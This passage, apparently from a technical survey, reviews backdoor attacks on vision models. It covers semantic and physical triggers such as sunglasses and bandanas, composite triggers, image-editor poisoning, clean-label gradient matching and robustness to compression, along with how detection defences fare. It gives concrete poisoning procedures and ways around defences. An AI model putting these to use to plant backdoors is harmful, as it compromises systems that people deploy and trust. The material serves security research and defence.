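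Bagdasaryan and colleagues argue that false positives are not well defined for their backdoor, because the model also correctly labels many real birds as birds. But a tester could count how many cars without the feature the model labels "bird" and compare that count with a clean model's. This would show, for example, whether a backdoor for green cars also responds to turquoise ones.

An attacker can avoid accidental triggering by choosing a feature that nobody else has, such as an unusual hat. The attacker then has to produce the training pictures and get the hat into the scene at test time.

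### Smiles and face filters

Facial expressions are an extreme case of a common feature. In *FaceHack*, Sarkar, Benkraouda and Maniatakos (2020) used them as triggers because a border official may ask travellers to remove their glasses but is less likely to give instructions about eyebrow movements. They also tested filters from the photo-editing app FaceApp.

The filter attack was source-specific, so it worked on only one of ten celebrities. The expression attack was all-to-one, so anyone who made the trigger expression would be identified as the target.

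| Trigger | ASR at the lower poisoning rate | ASR at the higher poisoning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Smile filter | 81.8% | 89.5% |
| Old-age filter | 70.0% | 85.0% |
| Young-age filter | 66.7% | 94.7% |
| Makeup filter | 58.3% | 68.4% |
| Natural smile | 70% | 90% |
| Narrowed eyes | 70% | 60% |
| Arched eyebrows | 40% | 70% |
| Slightly open mouth | 30% | 80% |

The poisoning rates were 10% and 15% for the filters, and 33% and 50% for the expressions. Rates this high are realistic only for an attacker who runs the training. The test sets were also tiny. Each expression result comes from ten images, so the drop from 70% to 60% for narrowed eyes is a difference of one image.

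Benign accuracy was above 90% for every trigger except arched eyebrows, where it was 86% to 87%. But the expression models learned people's identities from expressionless faces, and the benign test images did not show the trigger expression. If a third of ordinary photographs showed a smile and the backdoor worked on 90% of those, the model would misidentify about 30% of all photographs. A natural smile is therefore a plausible trigger only where people normally keep a neutral face.

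Filters pose less of this risk in a source-specific attack, because the filter has to appear on the right person's photograph. They also change more of the picture than a viewer might guess. The young-age filter altered 79% of the image, yet the result scored 97% for similarity on a standard test for near-duplicate pictures.

### Two ordinary features together

A composite trigger reduces accidental activation by requiring two common features in the same picture. *Composite Backdoor Attack for Deep Neural Network by Mixing Existing Benign Features* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2020) introduced the idea and tested it on seven tasks. The backdoored models' accuracy on benign inputs was comparable to that of the original models.

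EX-RAY gives an example from face recognition in which the attacker combines photographs of two people, A and B, in one image and labels it as a third person, C. The trained model recognises A and B normally when each appears alone but outputs "C" when they appear together, even in photographs where both look different from the training images.

This eases the supply problem because the attacker can make as many combined images as needed from ordinary pictures of A and B. It also makes accidental triggering less likely. If A and B each appear independently in 2% of photographs, both appear in only 0.04%. Real appearances are often related, though. Colleagues or couples, for example, are photographed together much more often, so a careful attacker would choose features that rarely appear together.

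### Letting an image editor add the object

Image generators offer another solution to the supply problem, because an attacker can add a rare object to as many pictures as necessary. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-specific and Compatible Triggers*, automated the process. Their method, VSSC, needs access only to the training data and works as follows:

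1. Give a large language model the names of the classes and ask for common objects that would look natural with all of them.
2. Insert each suggested object into some sample images, and keep the objects for which at least about half of the edits succeed.
3. Choose one object and use a generative image editor to add it to the training images that the attacker wants to poison. The editor picks a suitable position, size and lighting for each picture.
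4. Ask a model that understands both images and text whether the object is present and fits the background. Redo failed edits, discard images that keep failing, and give the rest the target label.

The last check raised the ASR by up to 10 percentage points. The choice of object also matters. When the team tried to add food bags to pictures of dogs, so few edits passed the check that the attack fell far short of its planned poisoning rate.

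Wang and colleagues poisoned 5% of the images in a set of 15 dog breeds and a set of 11 kinds of food. They tested the models on edited images and on 100 photographs of each real object:

| Trigger | ASR, edited images | ASR, real objects | ASR, real objects, 30% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red flower (dogs) | 95.7% | 65% | 89% |
| Harness (dogs) | 89.7% | 61% | 83% |
| Nuts (food) | 93.9% | 60% | 81% |
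| Strawberry (food) | 91.2% | 62% | 83% |

The attack also worked with real objects, which suggests that the models learned the objects themselves and not only traces left by the editor. Still, the ASR was about 30 points lower than with edited images. Editor traces and the greater variety of real photographs could each explain part of that gap. Testing the models on images that the same editor had altered without adding the object would help separate the two explanations.

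With 5% poisoning, an owner who photographs a dog in a harness has a 61% chance of activating the backdoor by accident, if the photograph resembles those in the test. Benign accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, but this average covers all dogs and does not separate out those wearing real harnesses.

People had trouble telling the edited pictures from genuine photographs. In a test with 40 viewers, 10 pictures with an added harness and 10 with a real one, 51.3% of the answers were wrong, about what guessing would give. For the other attacks, viewers instead compared altered images with ordinary ones, and 35.4% of answers were wrong for WaNet and 21.4% for BppAttack. BppAttack's own study had reported 49.4%.

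If the classes are very different, there may be no object that suits them all. For a dataset of animals and vehicles, the team tried adding red flowers to every class, which looked odd on some vehicles, and adding collars only to the animals. Both versions had high attack success rates in the classes where the team inserted the object.

In *Beyond Corner Patches*, Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026) applied edited triggers to federated learning. They gave an image editor instructions such as "add black sunglasses to this person" and discarded faulty results by hand. Two of the eight participants were malicious, and each had 300 edited faces labelled "black hair". In a second task, the trigger was a small blue cap placed above stop signs.

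Because the attacker has each picture with and without the sunglasses, training can compare the two directly. The attack, called SABLE, adds two terms to the usual classification loss. One pushes the internal features of the two versions apart until their squared distance reaches a set margin:

max(0, δ − ‖φ(x) − φ(T(x))‖²)

Here φ gives the features just before the final layer, and δ is the margin. The other term keeps the participant's weights close to the shared model, so that the server is less likely to reject them as outliers.

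With plain averaging, these terms raised the ASR for the sunglasses from 77.2% to 81.3%, so the trigger works fairly well without them. They mattered more when the server used MultiKrum, a rule that keeps only the updates most similar to the others. There they raised the ASR from 52.1% to 84.5%, although benign accuracy was 79.5%, compared with 87.5% for training without the malicious participants. The blue cap reached an ASR of at least 90% under all five averaging rules tested. Herath and colleagues built their triggered test images with the same editing method, so these results don't measure how the models respond to real sunglasses or caps.

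### What defences find

Defences that search for an artificial pattern have trouble with semantic triggers. Wenger and colleagues tested four such defences on six backdoors from their dataset search. Neural Cleanse flagged the correct target label in 16% of the models, while Activation Clustering found 9.7% of the poisoned images and STRIP found 4%. Spectral Signatures found 65%, but removing the images it flagged and retraining reduced the attack success rate by only 4% on average, evidently because the remaining poisoned images were enough for the model to learn the trigger.

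The eight facial triggers gave similar results. Neural Cleanse identified the correct label only for arched eyebrows, and Spectral Signatures clearly separated the poisoned images only for the slightly open mouth.

Defences that repair a model or alter its training had mixed results against VSSC. Wang and colleagues compared five on the dog dataset, with a stamped patch for reference:

| Defence | ASR, patch | ASR, red flower | ASR, harness |
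|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.6% | 95.7% | 89.7% |
| ABL, which tries to train a clean model on poisoned data | 1.9% | 64.7% | 73.9% |
| ANP, which prunes neurons sensitive to small weight changes | 0.0% | 16.2% | 60.2% |
| DDE, which looks for neurons with unusual outputs | 5.4% | 87.8% | 86.8% |
| Fine-Pruning | 6.1% | 18.4% | 26.5% |
| i-BAU, which retrains the model against adversarial changes | 1.3% | 16.4% | 1.4% |

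The patch was easier to remove in every case, though the harness was nearly as easy to remove under i-BAU. One likely reason is that a network trained on photographs already has neurons that respond to flowers and straps and uses them on clean images, so there are few trigger-only neurons to prune.

Searching for larger triggers causes false alarms, because clean models also respond to large natural features. Liu and colleagues ran ABS, the neuron-based search that can find filter backdoors, on models from TrojAI, a backdoor-detection competition. When they allowed triggers of up to 3,200 pixels, ABS wrongly flagged more than 400 of 552 clean models. A composite trigger can be as large as a person, so a search broad enough to include it also flags many clean models. In Lin and colleagues' tests, neither Neural Cleanse nor ABS found any of the composite backdoors.

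EX-RAY tries to separate planted triggers from natural ones. It first finds the smallest set of neurons that distinguishes two classes, meaning that swapping their values between the classes also swaps the predictions. It then finds the neurons that distinguish clean images from the same images with the suspected trigger. If the two sets largely overlap, the trigger consists of ordinary class features, like the junco's beak, and EX-RAY treats it as natural.

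EX-RAY removed 78% to 100% of ABS's false alarms, but missed up to 30% more of the planted backdoors. It also helped detect composite triggers. EX-RAY would normally classify a sunglasses trigger as planted, because sunglasses don't distinguish one person from another. But if the target person wears sunglasses in most of the training photographs, EX-RAY could mistake a planted trigger for a natural one.

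Beatrix can detect at least one composite backdoor without searching for a trigger. *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* reports a CIFAR-10 test in which an airplane and a car together produced the label "bird", and the method flagged only that class. Beatrix focuses on pairs of features, which suits a trigger made from two familiar objects in an unfamiliar combination.

Researchers disagree about whether a defence should ignore natural triggers. Liu and colleagues want to filter them out, because the model's creator did nothing wrong and a scanner that constantly raises false alarms is of little use. Tao, Wang and colleagues consider them as dangerous as planted triggers, since an attacker can exploit either. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), they report finding 315 natural triggers in 56 normally trained models downloaded from the internet, while scanners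 designed for planted backdoors found at most 65. A trigger's origin matters when deciding whether to trust a model's developer, but a natural trigger that an attacker can reproduce is still a security problem for anyone deploying the model.

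## Do triggers work as real objects in front of a camera?

An ordinary pair of sunglasses or a bandana can activate the backdoor in a face recogniser almost every time when the wearer faces the camera in decent light. Awkward angles and poor lighting can make a similar trigger fail in nine photographs out of ten, unless the attacker has prepared the model for these conditions.

Physical triggers appeal to attackers because they don't require editing the image file. To use a digitally stamped patch against a door camera, an attacker needs access to the software between the camera and the classifier. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (Wenger, Passanati and colleagues, 2020) argues that few real attackers would have such access. An attacker who wears a physical trigger only has to walk up to the camera. WaNet's warp still worked when a phone photographed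 the image on a screen, but the attacker had to edit the image first.

### What happens between the object and the classifier

A digital patch reaches the classifier with the pixels the attacker chose, while the image of a real object first passes through a lens, a sensor and software. Doubling the distance halves the object's width in the photograph, so a sticker 40 pixels wide at two metres is 20 pixels wide at four. Face recognisers partly compensate by cropping the face and enlarging it to a standard size, but this cannot restore lost detail. Turning a flat sticker away from the camera by an angle θ reduces its apparent width to cos θ of its full width, or half at 60°.

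Shade darkens the trigger, strong sunlight washes out its colours, and hair or a hand can hide part of it. If the attacker prints the trigger, the ink and paper change its colours too. The camera then adds noise and usually compresses the picture.

Very faint triggers are unlikely to work in front of a camera. Liu, Qiao and colleagues argue in *DETOUR* (2026) that a physical trigger has to be visible because cameras don't capture tiny changes well. The attacker therefore relies on people seeing the object without finding it suspicious.

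### Two pairs of glasses

Chen and colleagues, who introduced blending, also tested real glasses on the same face recogniser, DeepID. They photographed each of five friends from five angles in black sunglasses and from five angles in red-framed reading glasses, which gave 50 photographs.

For each test, they held back one wearer's five photographs and poisoned the training set with the 20 photographs of the other four people in the same glasses. They also faintly blended the glasses into up to 180 faces from a public dataset and added those images to the training set. This version of the attack needed both the photographs and the blended images.

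The results depended on who wore the glasses. With 40 poisoned images, two people in sunglasses passed as the target in all five of their photographs. The other three never did so in all five, even with 200 poisoned images. The reading glasses were less reliable, but with 80 poisoned images every wearer passed as the target in at least one of five photographs. The attack worked even in some photographs that showed little more than the side of the frame.

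Each person's attack success rate (ASR) comes from only five photographs, so one photograph changes it by 20 percentage points. The ASR also depended on the network. On VGG-Face, one person in reading glasses reached 100% with 20 poisoned images, while 200 were not enough to reach 100% on DeepID.

### Seven objects on ten people

Wenger and colleagues ran a much larger test. They photographed ten volunteers indoors and outdoors with a phone, without a trigger and with each of seven objects: coloured dot stickers, sunglasses, two temporary face tattoos, white tape, a bandana and clip-on earrings. Of the 3,205 photographs, 535 show no trigger.

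They used a dirty-label attack and assumed that the attacker can add training images but cannot control the training. Three networks had already learned to recognise faces from large public datasets, and the team retrained the last two layers of each to recognise the volunteers. They repeated every attack with each volunteer as the target and averaged the results. At a poisoning rate of 25%, they were:

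| Trigger | VGG16 ASR | DenseNet ASR | ResNet50 ASR | Benign accuracy (VGG16 / DenseNet / ResNet50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dots | 100% | 96% | 98% | 98% / 90% / 90% |
| Sunglasses | 100% | 94% | 100% | 100% / 99% / 100% |
| Tattoo, outline | 99% | 95% | 99% | 99% / 92% / 90% |
| Tattoo, filled in | 99% | 95% | 99% | 99% / 93% / 90% |
| White tape | 98% | 81% | 95% | 98% / 94% / 97% |
| Bandana | 98% | 98% | 99% | 100% / 94% / 100% |
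| Earrings | 69% | 85% | 58% | 92% / 63% / 89% |

Six of the seven objects reached at least 98% on VGG16. The backdoor was less well hidden in DenseNet and ResNet50, where the dots lowered accuracy by about ten percentage points. Without poisoning, all three networks were 99% to 100% accurate.

A poisoning rate of 25% is very high. The clean training set had about 428 photographs, so the attacker added about 143. The target person had only about 43 genuine training photographs, so roughly three quarters of the images with that person's label showed the trigger. An attacker could easily take 143 photographs, but a user who looked through that person's folder would notice them.

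In a second experiment, Wenger and colleagues tested a weaker attacker. They mixed the volunteers with 65 public figures, made one of the public figures the target, and let the attacker poison only the volunteers' share of the data. The sunglasses, bandana and tattoos still had ASRs of 97% to 100%, while the dots fell to 85% and the tape to 68%. In a few tests with up to 500 people, the sunglasses and bandana stayed above 95%.

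The same volunteers also appear in the poisoned training photographs and the triggered test photographs, so the high rates don't show that a stranger could put on the sunglasses and pass as the target. Chen and colleagues tested unfamiliar wearers, and their results were much less consistent. The results come from retraining only the last layers of an existing face recogniser, which is common practice, but they may not apply to a network trained from scratch.

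Wenger and colleagues also tested a smiley sticker as a trigger in object recognition, using nine classes such as mugs and backpacks. Both ASR and benign accuracy were around 90% or higher once the poisoning rate reached 10%. However, the clean images came from ImageNet, while the poisoned ones showed objects in the researchers' own surroundings, so the model could have learned to tell the two sets apart without using the sticker. Photographs of the same objects without the sticker would help rule this out.

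### Why the earrings failed

Poisoning more images did not solve the problem with earrings. At a 40% poisoning rate on VGG16, the attack success rate reached only 80%, and benign accuracy fell to 75%. Size probably wasn't the cause, because the tattoos were about as small and worked well.

Wenger and colleagues suspected that the earring's position made it a weak trigger. Saliency maps showed that the backdoored network still relied mainly on the middle of the face, even when the person wore earrings. They then used an image editor to move the earring to different distances and angles from the centre of the face, and trained three new models for each position. The attack success rate fell as the earring moved outwards.

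They also moved objects on and off the face and retrained VGG16 each time:

| Trigger | ASR on the face | ASR off the face | Benign accuracy off the face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earrings | 99% | 69% | 91% |
| Bandana | 98% | 72% | 93% |
| Sunglasses | 99% | 81% | 90% |

Benign accuracy was 100% for all three objects when they were on the face. The same earring works as a trigger in one place and fails in another, probably because the network's early layers had learned to ignore whatever surrounds a face, and training on the poisoned images could change only the last two layers.

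On DenseNet, triggers off the face had ASRs of 86% to 100%, but benign accuracy was only 63% to 82%. The networks also tended to give the target label to clean faces, which partly explains the high ASRs. Wenger and colleagues think that a network that cannot detect the earring instead links some facial features in the poisoned photographs to the target label.

### Blur, distance and awkward angles

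To imitate camera faults, Wenger and colleagues applied increasing amounts of blur, JPEG compression and random noise to the test photographs, but not to the training images. The sunglasses and bandana kept a high ASR even when these changes visibly reduced accuracy on clean faces. For some of the smaller triggers, ASR and accuracy on clean faces fell together, so an image poor enough to stop the trigger was often too poor for ordinary recognition as well.

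They also filmed volunteers wearing the bandana in a new location, and the classifier gave the target label to 95% of the faces taken from the video. Still, digital blur cannot reproduce a face turned away from the camera. In *Robust Backdoor Attacks against Deep Neural Networks in Real Physical World*, Xue, He and colleagues (2021) criticise the earlier photographs as close to ideal, because people faced the camera at a suitable distance and wore the trigger just as they did in the training images.

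Their own method, PTB, prepares the network for worse conditions. In each round of training, every poisoned image has a 50% chance of undergoing simulated changes. The changes resize it to 0.8–1.2 times its original size, turn it by up to 90° sideways or up and down, rotate it in the image plane, change its brightness and add noise.

The team trained a face recogniser on 100 people and then photographed the attacker with a black square six centimetres wide on the forehead, a black triangle or black-framed glasses. They used 20 photographs per setting and averaged over five targets:

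| Trigger | Easy conditions, without PTB | Easy conditions, with PTB | Difficult conditions, without PTB | Difficult conditions, with PTB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 91% | 99% | 5% | 78% |
| Triangle | 96% | 97% | 11% | 82% |
| Glasses | 96% | 100% | 9% | 79% |

In a separate test with one target, 50 poisoned images gave an attack success rate of 90% in difficult conditions with PTB and 15% without it. They made up about 0.5% of the training set, but a third of the images with the target's label.

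The drop without PTB suggests that tests on tidy portraits can overstate how well an attack works. The gain from PTB is harder to interpret. The method alters only the poisoned images, so the network may have partly learned that a tilted, dark or noisy face belongs to the target. Photographs of the attacker in the same conditions without the square would reveal this, but Xue and colleagues report none. They also don't say which distances, angles or light levels counted as difficult. They describe the attack as data poisoning, but changing images in every round requires control of the training. An attacker who only supplies data would have to submit altered copies instead.

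### Triggers at different distances in a scene

Object detectors face larger changes in scale than face recognisers because they usually process the whole scene. Liu and colleagues trained a detector on images with a 50-pixel trigger patch in the top left corner. The attack success rate was 87% when the test patch was the same size, about 70% at 100 pixels and below 10% at 10 pixels. A real object that appears 50 pixels wide at two metres would appear only 10 pixels wide at ten metres.

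Position mattered even more. A fixed patch had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 21% when it was moved across the image, compared with 94% in the corner used for training. DETOUR instead trains on images with a mug, photographed from many sides, pasted in at varying sizes and positions. Its ASR averaged 91% across positions for a 50-pixel mug and 87% for a 70-pixel one.

Variety in training therefore makes a trigger far more flexible, but the attack is demanding, since the attacker controlled the training and poisoned 30% to 70% of the images. The reported tests used a digitally pasted mug, so they do not cover real lighting or a real camera.

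*CIS-BA* (Zhao, Lang and colleagues, 2025) uses a spatial relationship, a person under an umbrella, as the trigger. The top of the person must fall within the height of the umbrella's outline, and the person's left and right edges within its width. Moving away from the camera shrinks both outlines together, so the relationship stays the same.

They relabelled 1.5% of a large public set of photographs and tested two detectors on six videos. When a person with an umbrella moved between 1 and 17 metres from the camera, the detectors labelled the person as a stop sign in 98.7% and 99.5% of frames. During a full turn at 5.5 metres, the rates were 99.9% and 95.7%.

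These are the best results for distance and angle, but they come from six videos totalling 98 seconds (5,880 frames at 60 frames per second). Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so they provide less evidence than the same number of separate photographs would. The poisoned training photographs also showed many different people and umbrellas, and this variety may explain the robustness as much as the geometry does.

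### Poisoning without photographs of the object

An attacker may be able to avoid the effort of photographing many people with the trigger. Wenger and colleagues photographed the sunglasses and the bandana against a blank background, cut them out and pasted them onto clean faces for training. The resulting models responded to the real objects about as often as to the pasted ones. The earlier test of a Post-it on a stop sign also suggested this, but it used only one photograph.

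Pasted sunglasses still leave a visible trigger and a wrong label in the training set. *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World* (Dao, Le and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that avoids both. The attacker wants one person, the source, to be classified as the target when wearing the trigger. To poison the training set, the attacker adds a little noise to correctly labelled photographs of the target without the trigger.

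The most effective version chooses the noise by gradient matching. A gradient is the direction in which a training example pushes the network's weights. The attacker computes two gradients on a substitute model:

- g₁ comes from learning the noisy photographs of the target with their correct label.
- g₂ comes from learning to give the target label to photographs of the source wearing the trigger.

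The attacker then adjusts the noise to minimise 1 − (g₁ · g₂)/(‖g₁‖ ‖g₂‖). This score is 0 when the gradients point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. When the score is low, training on the noisy photographs changes the network in much the same way as training on mislabelled photographs of the source in sunglasses.

Dao and colleagues collected 21,238 photographs of ten volunteers and seven accessories. They poisoned 10% of the target's photographs, or about 1% of the whole training set. With sunglasses as the trigger and pixels changed by up to 16 steps, the ASR was between 97.8% and 100% for all five source-target pairs. With a limit of 8 steps, it ranged from 0% to 98%. A penalty that smooths the noise raised the ASR for another pair from 52% to 98% at the 8-step limit and made the noise less visible.

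Adding correctly labelled photographs of the target in real sunglasses worked for only one of the five pairs. In that pair, the attack success rate was already 26% without poisoning, apparently because the target often wore black eyeglasses.

The attack is more limited than it appears from these figures. The attacker knew the network's architecture and had the training data, and the attack was generally weaker when the victim used a different architecture. On animal photographs, where a tennis ball was meant to make the network classify a cat as another species, the ASR never exceeded 37%. The ball leaves most of the cat visible, whereas sunglasses hide the eyes. Pasted sunglasses were a less reliable substitute here. When the attacker used them to compute the noise, the ASR for one pair fell from 99% to 0%.

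### Other people's hats and glasses

An object used as a trigger may look like things that other people wear. Wenger and colleagues photographed their volunteers in 26 other accessories, including masks, scarves and headbands. More than half of these accessories activated a backdoor whose trigger was a bandana over 50% of the time.

The sunglasses backdoor seemed much more precise. The 26 accessories activated it 20% of the time on average, and only one of 15 other pairs of sunglasses activated it at all. But three of the volunteers wore eyeglasses in their clean training photographs, so the network had learned that glasses alone do not indicate the target. When the team retrained the models without those three people, all 15 pairs activated the backdoor every time.

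This may also explain why other glasses never activated the backdoor in Chen and colleagues' tests, since their much larger training set probably included many people in glasses. An attacker can deliberately add such examples to the training set. Adding correctly labelled photographs of volunteers in five other bandanas greatly reduced the false activations but did not eliminate them. WaNet's noise mode uses the same idea.

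A source-specific attack is meant to work only when a chosen person, the source, wears the trigger object. When other people wore Dao and colleagues' fake beard, the model still labelled them as the target 12.5% of the time. Penalising this response while computing the noise cut the rate to 3.9%. The penalty barely helped with look-alike objects worn by the source, which still activated the backdoor about half the time.

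### What defences find

Wenger and colleagues tested four defences on the six triggers that worked. The table shows the share of backdoored models that Neural Cleanse flagged and, for the other defences, the share of poisoned or triggered images they found.

| Trigger | Neural Cleanse | Spectral Signatures | Activation Clustering | STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dots | 60% | 44% | 43% | 34% |
| Sunglasses | 10% | 41% | 47% | 41% |
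| Tattoo, outline | 0% | 43% | 54% | 11% |
| Tattoo, filled in | 0% | 44% | 48% | 21% |
| White tape | 30% | 41% | 41% | 39% |
| Bandana | 0% | 45% | 42% | 39% |

Retraining without the images that Spectral Signatures flagged lowered the attack success rate by less than two percentage points. Activation Clustering wrongly flagged 58% to 74% of clean images. Wenger and colleagues explain that real objects excite many of the same neurons as clean faces, and that STRIP's blending makes the objects hard to see.

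The high poisoning rate could also explain why the two defences that inspect training data failed. Both are designed for cases where poisoned images are a minority of the target class, but here, as in the ISSBA tests, they were the majority. Neural Cleanse and STRIP do not depend on that proportion, so their failures are better evidence that physical triggers are hard to detect.

Dao and colleagues' results are consistent with this. They poisoned only 10% of the target's photographs. In the one pair they tested, Spectral Signatures removed 97% of the poisoned images and cut the ASR from 99.7% to 0%, but it also discarded about 20% of the clean images. Activation Clustering removed 62% of the poisoned images, but the rest were enough to keep the ASR at 99.7%. The two attacks differ in other ways too, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the poisoning rate.

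Because wearable triggers come from a fairly short list of objects, a defender can also search through likely candidates. In *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, Raj, Pal and Arora (2021) first search for a compact pattern that produces the suspected target label, much as Neural Cleanse does. They then compare this pattern with pictures of 50 accessories, place each accessory where it fits best and measure how often it makes the network misclassify images.

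They tested the method on 50 backdoored networks, each with a different accessory as its trigger. The defender's pictures showed objects that were similar to the triggers but not identical. The method's top five suggestions included an object of the right type and colour for 74% of the networks, compared with 56% when the team tried every accessory in many positions and sizes. When the trigger combined two objects, such as a hat and a bow tie, the figures fell to 20% and 0%.

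Deciding whether a network has a backdoor at all was harder. At the reported threshold, the method caught most of the backdoored networks but also flagged half of the clean ones. Raj and colleagues suggest that the method had found accidental backdoors in these clean networks. They pasted the accessories onto faces digitally throughout, so it is still unclear how well the method finds triggers learned from real photographs.

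## Which triggers survive resizing, compression and augmentation?

Coarse, strong triggers usually survive image processing, but fine, faint ones often disappear. Even a bold patch can stop working if it moves by a few pixels. An attacker who anticipates the processing can prepare the model for it, though the trigger may fail if the guess is wrong.

### Where the image changes

An image can change at three points. Training often includes augmentation, which randomly flips, crops or otherwise alters the training images so that the model learns to ignore such changes. Before prediction, preprocessing may resize or clean up the image. Software may also compress training or test images when someone saves, uploads or downloads them.

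A backdoor works best when the trigger in the test image matches the one in training. Preprocessing only the test image can break this match. Compressing both training and test images preserves it but may leave too little of the trigger for the model to learn.

Augmentation can help or hurt the attacker. If training flips half of the images from left to right, a patch in the right corner appears in the left corner half the time, still with the target label. The model learns to respond to the patch in either corner, which makes the trigger more robust. But if augmentation cuts the patch into pieces or moves it into images with other labels, the link between the patch and the target label weakens, and the model may never learn it.

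### Moving a patch by three pixels

Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, measured how closely a test trigger has to match the training trigger. They added a 3×3 black-and-grey square to the bottom right corner of CIFAR-10 images and trained VGG-19 and ResNet-34. Moving the square by two or three pixels at test time cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 100% to below 50%.

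The grey pixels had a value of 128 in training. Making them darker at test time sharply reduced the attack success rate, while making them brighter had little effect. This fits the many attacks that use a stronger trigger at test time than in training.

A defender who does not know where the trigger is can still move it by transforming the whole image. The team tried flipping each test image from left to right and, separately, shrinking it by a few pixels and randomly padding it with black to restore its size. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on VGG-19 and ResNet-34, in that order. In the last three rows, the attacker had randomly flipped, shrunk and padded the poisoned images during training.

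| Attack | Unchanged | Flipped | Shrunk by 2 pixels | Shrunk by 4 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 100% / 100% | 1.1% / 0.8% | 22.7% / 14.9% | 1.6% / 1.5% |
| Blended trigger | 100% / 100% | 0.9% / 0.8% | 40.8% / 18.2% | 1.8% / 1.8% |
| Label-consistent attack | 95.6% / 98.7% | 95.7% / 98.8% | 67.1% / 24.2% | 3.7% / 4.8% |
| Patch, prepared | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
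| Blended trigger, prepared | 99.9% / 100% | 99.9% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 98.7% / 99.5% |
| Label-consistent attack, prepared | 86.0% / 96.4% | 86.3% / 97.3% | 97.2% / 97.4% | 90.9% / 98.7% |

Flipping had no effect on the label-consistent attack because its trigger is symmetrical. For the other two attacks, flipping lowered benign accuracy by less than one percentage point. Shrinking by four pixels lowered it by 2.5 to 4.3 points.

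Shrinking the image by four pixels works better than shrinking it by two, partly because the smaller image can sit in more positions. A 30-pixel image fits into a 32-pixel frame in nine positions, and only one of them leaves the patch in its corner. A 28-pixel image has 25 possible positions, so the patch stays in its corner about 4% of the time, and the patch is also slightly smaller.

The flip defence is probably less useful than these results suggest, because the unprepared models had evidently not seen flipped patches in training. Random flips are a routine augmentation for photographs, and a user who trains with them would unintentionally teach the model to respond to the mirrored patch too.

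Shrinking an image can also erase triggers that cover all of it. A common way to halve an image's width and height is to average each 2×2 group of pixels. In the single-pixel checkerboard of Yang and colleagues, each group contains two pixels raised by 10 steps and two lowered by 10, so the pattern averages to zero. A checkerboard of 2×2 blocks keeps its full strength if the blocks line up with the groups.

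### Preparing the model for the changes

The prepared attacks in the table are an example of transformation-aware poisoning, in which the attacker trains the model on altered versions of the trigger. Their high success under shrinking may be partly due to the black border around shrunken images, which the model could have learned as a second trigger. Li, Zhai and colleagues transformed only the poisoned images, so in training a black border always came with the target label.

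The label-consistent results on VGG-19 fit this suspicion, because the ASR rose from 86.0% on unchanged images to 97.2% on shrunken ones. Shrinking and padding clean images would show how often the border alone produces the target label, but the paper does not report this test. Flipping adds no border, so the flip results are more convincing.

The team also printed some triggered CIFAR-10 images and photographed them from near and far. The prepared patch attack produced the target label in every photograph, while the ordinary one failed. They do not say how many photographs they took, so the test is only a demonstration.

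Xue and colleagues developed a method that prepares a face recogniser for tilts, poor light and noise. They found that it also helps when the trigger is in a different place on the face. With a black square on the chin instead of the forehead, the method raised the average ASR in difficult conditions from 10% to 75%, though results ranged from 65% to 85% depending on the target.

Preparing for these transformations can also require more poisoned images. Hammoud and Ghanem found that JPEG compression of test images reduced the attack success rate of their frequency trigger to almost 0%. When they trained on compressed copies of the poisoned images, the rate stayed above 80%, even at a compression level that lowered benign accuracy by ten percentage points.

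On uncompressed CIFAR-10 images, however, this preparation lowered the ASR from 72.3% to 18.0% at a poisoning rate of 0.2%, but only from 99.4% to 96.5% at 1%. The drop likely occurs because the model has to learn several versions of the trigger from the same small number of images.

### How JPEG removes a trigger

JPEG separates an image into one brightness channel and two colour channels, and often halves the resolution of the colour channels. It then cuts each channel into 8×8-pixel blocks and applies the discrete cosine transform (DCT) to each block. It divides each DCT coefficient by a number called the quantisation step and rounds the result. To rebuild the image, the software multiplies the rounded numbers by the same steps.

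With a step of 16, a coefficient of 7 becomes 7/16 = 0.44, which rounds to 0, so that wave disappears. A coefficient of 12 becomes 12/16 = 0.75, which rounds to 1 and is decoded as 16. Steps are generally larger for fine detail than for coarse shading, and they grow as the quality setting falls.

A trigger adds to the image's existing content, so compression can erase the same trigger in one block and enlarge it in another. Suppose the trigger adds 7 to a coefficient and the quantization step is 16. If the image's own coefficient is 0, the total of 7 rounds to 0 and the trigger vanishes. If it is 5, the total of 12 rounds to 16, while the clean image's 5 rounds to 0, so the trigger's contribution grows from 7 to 16. Fine-detail coefficients are close to zero in most photographs, so a faint trigger made of fine detail usually vanishes.

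This gives a rough prediction for each kind of trigger:

- A white 3×3 patch on a mid-grey background raises the average-brightness coefficient of its block by about 143, or nine steps of 16. It should survive.
- An overlay that brightens a smooth area by 24 pixel values raises the same coefficient by 192, or twelve steps. It should survive too, although an overlay of random noise would lose much of its fine detail.
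- WaNet's warp mainly changes edges, so it should survive in part.
- BppAttack's colour reduction makes small changes that differ from pixel to pixel, and most of them should vanish.
- FTrojan's waves are fine and very faint, so almost nothing of them should remain.
- Text hidden in the last bits of the pixel values should vanish as well. ISSBA's hidden text is harder to predict, because its encoder makes larger changes that depend on the image.

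### What the measurements found

Li, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression*, tested three of these triggers in a realistic setting. The attacker releases a poisoned dataset, and every image in it, clean or poisoned, goes through the same compression before the user trains on it. With JPEG, the ASRs were:

| Trigger | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | GTSRB, ResNet-18 |
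|---|---|---|---|
| FTrojan's waves | 10.8% | 11.3% | 30.0% |
| BppAttack's colour reduction | 43.9% | 13.0% | 43.2% |
| WaNet's warp | 73.3% | 17.4% | 72.0% |

The order matches the prediction, but the choice of network matters as much as the choice of trigger. The warp worked on most images with ResNet-18 but on few with MobileNetV2. FTrojan's attack success rate on CIFAR-10 was close to the 10% expected by chance.

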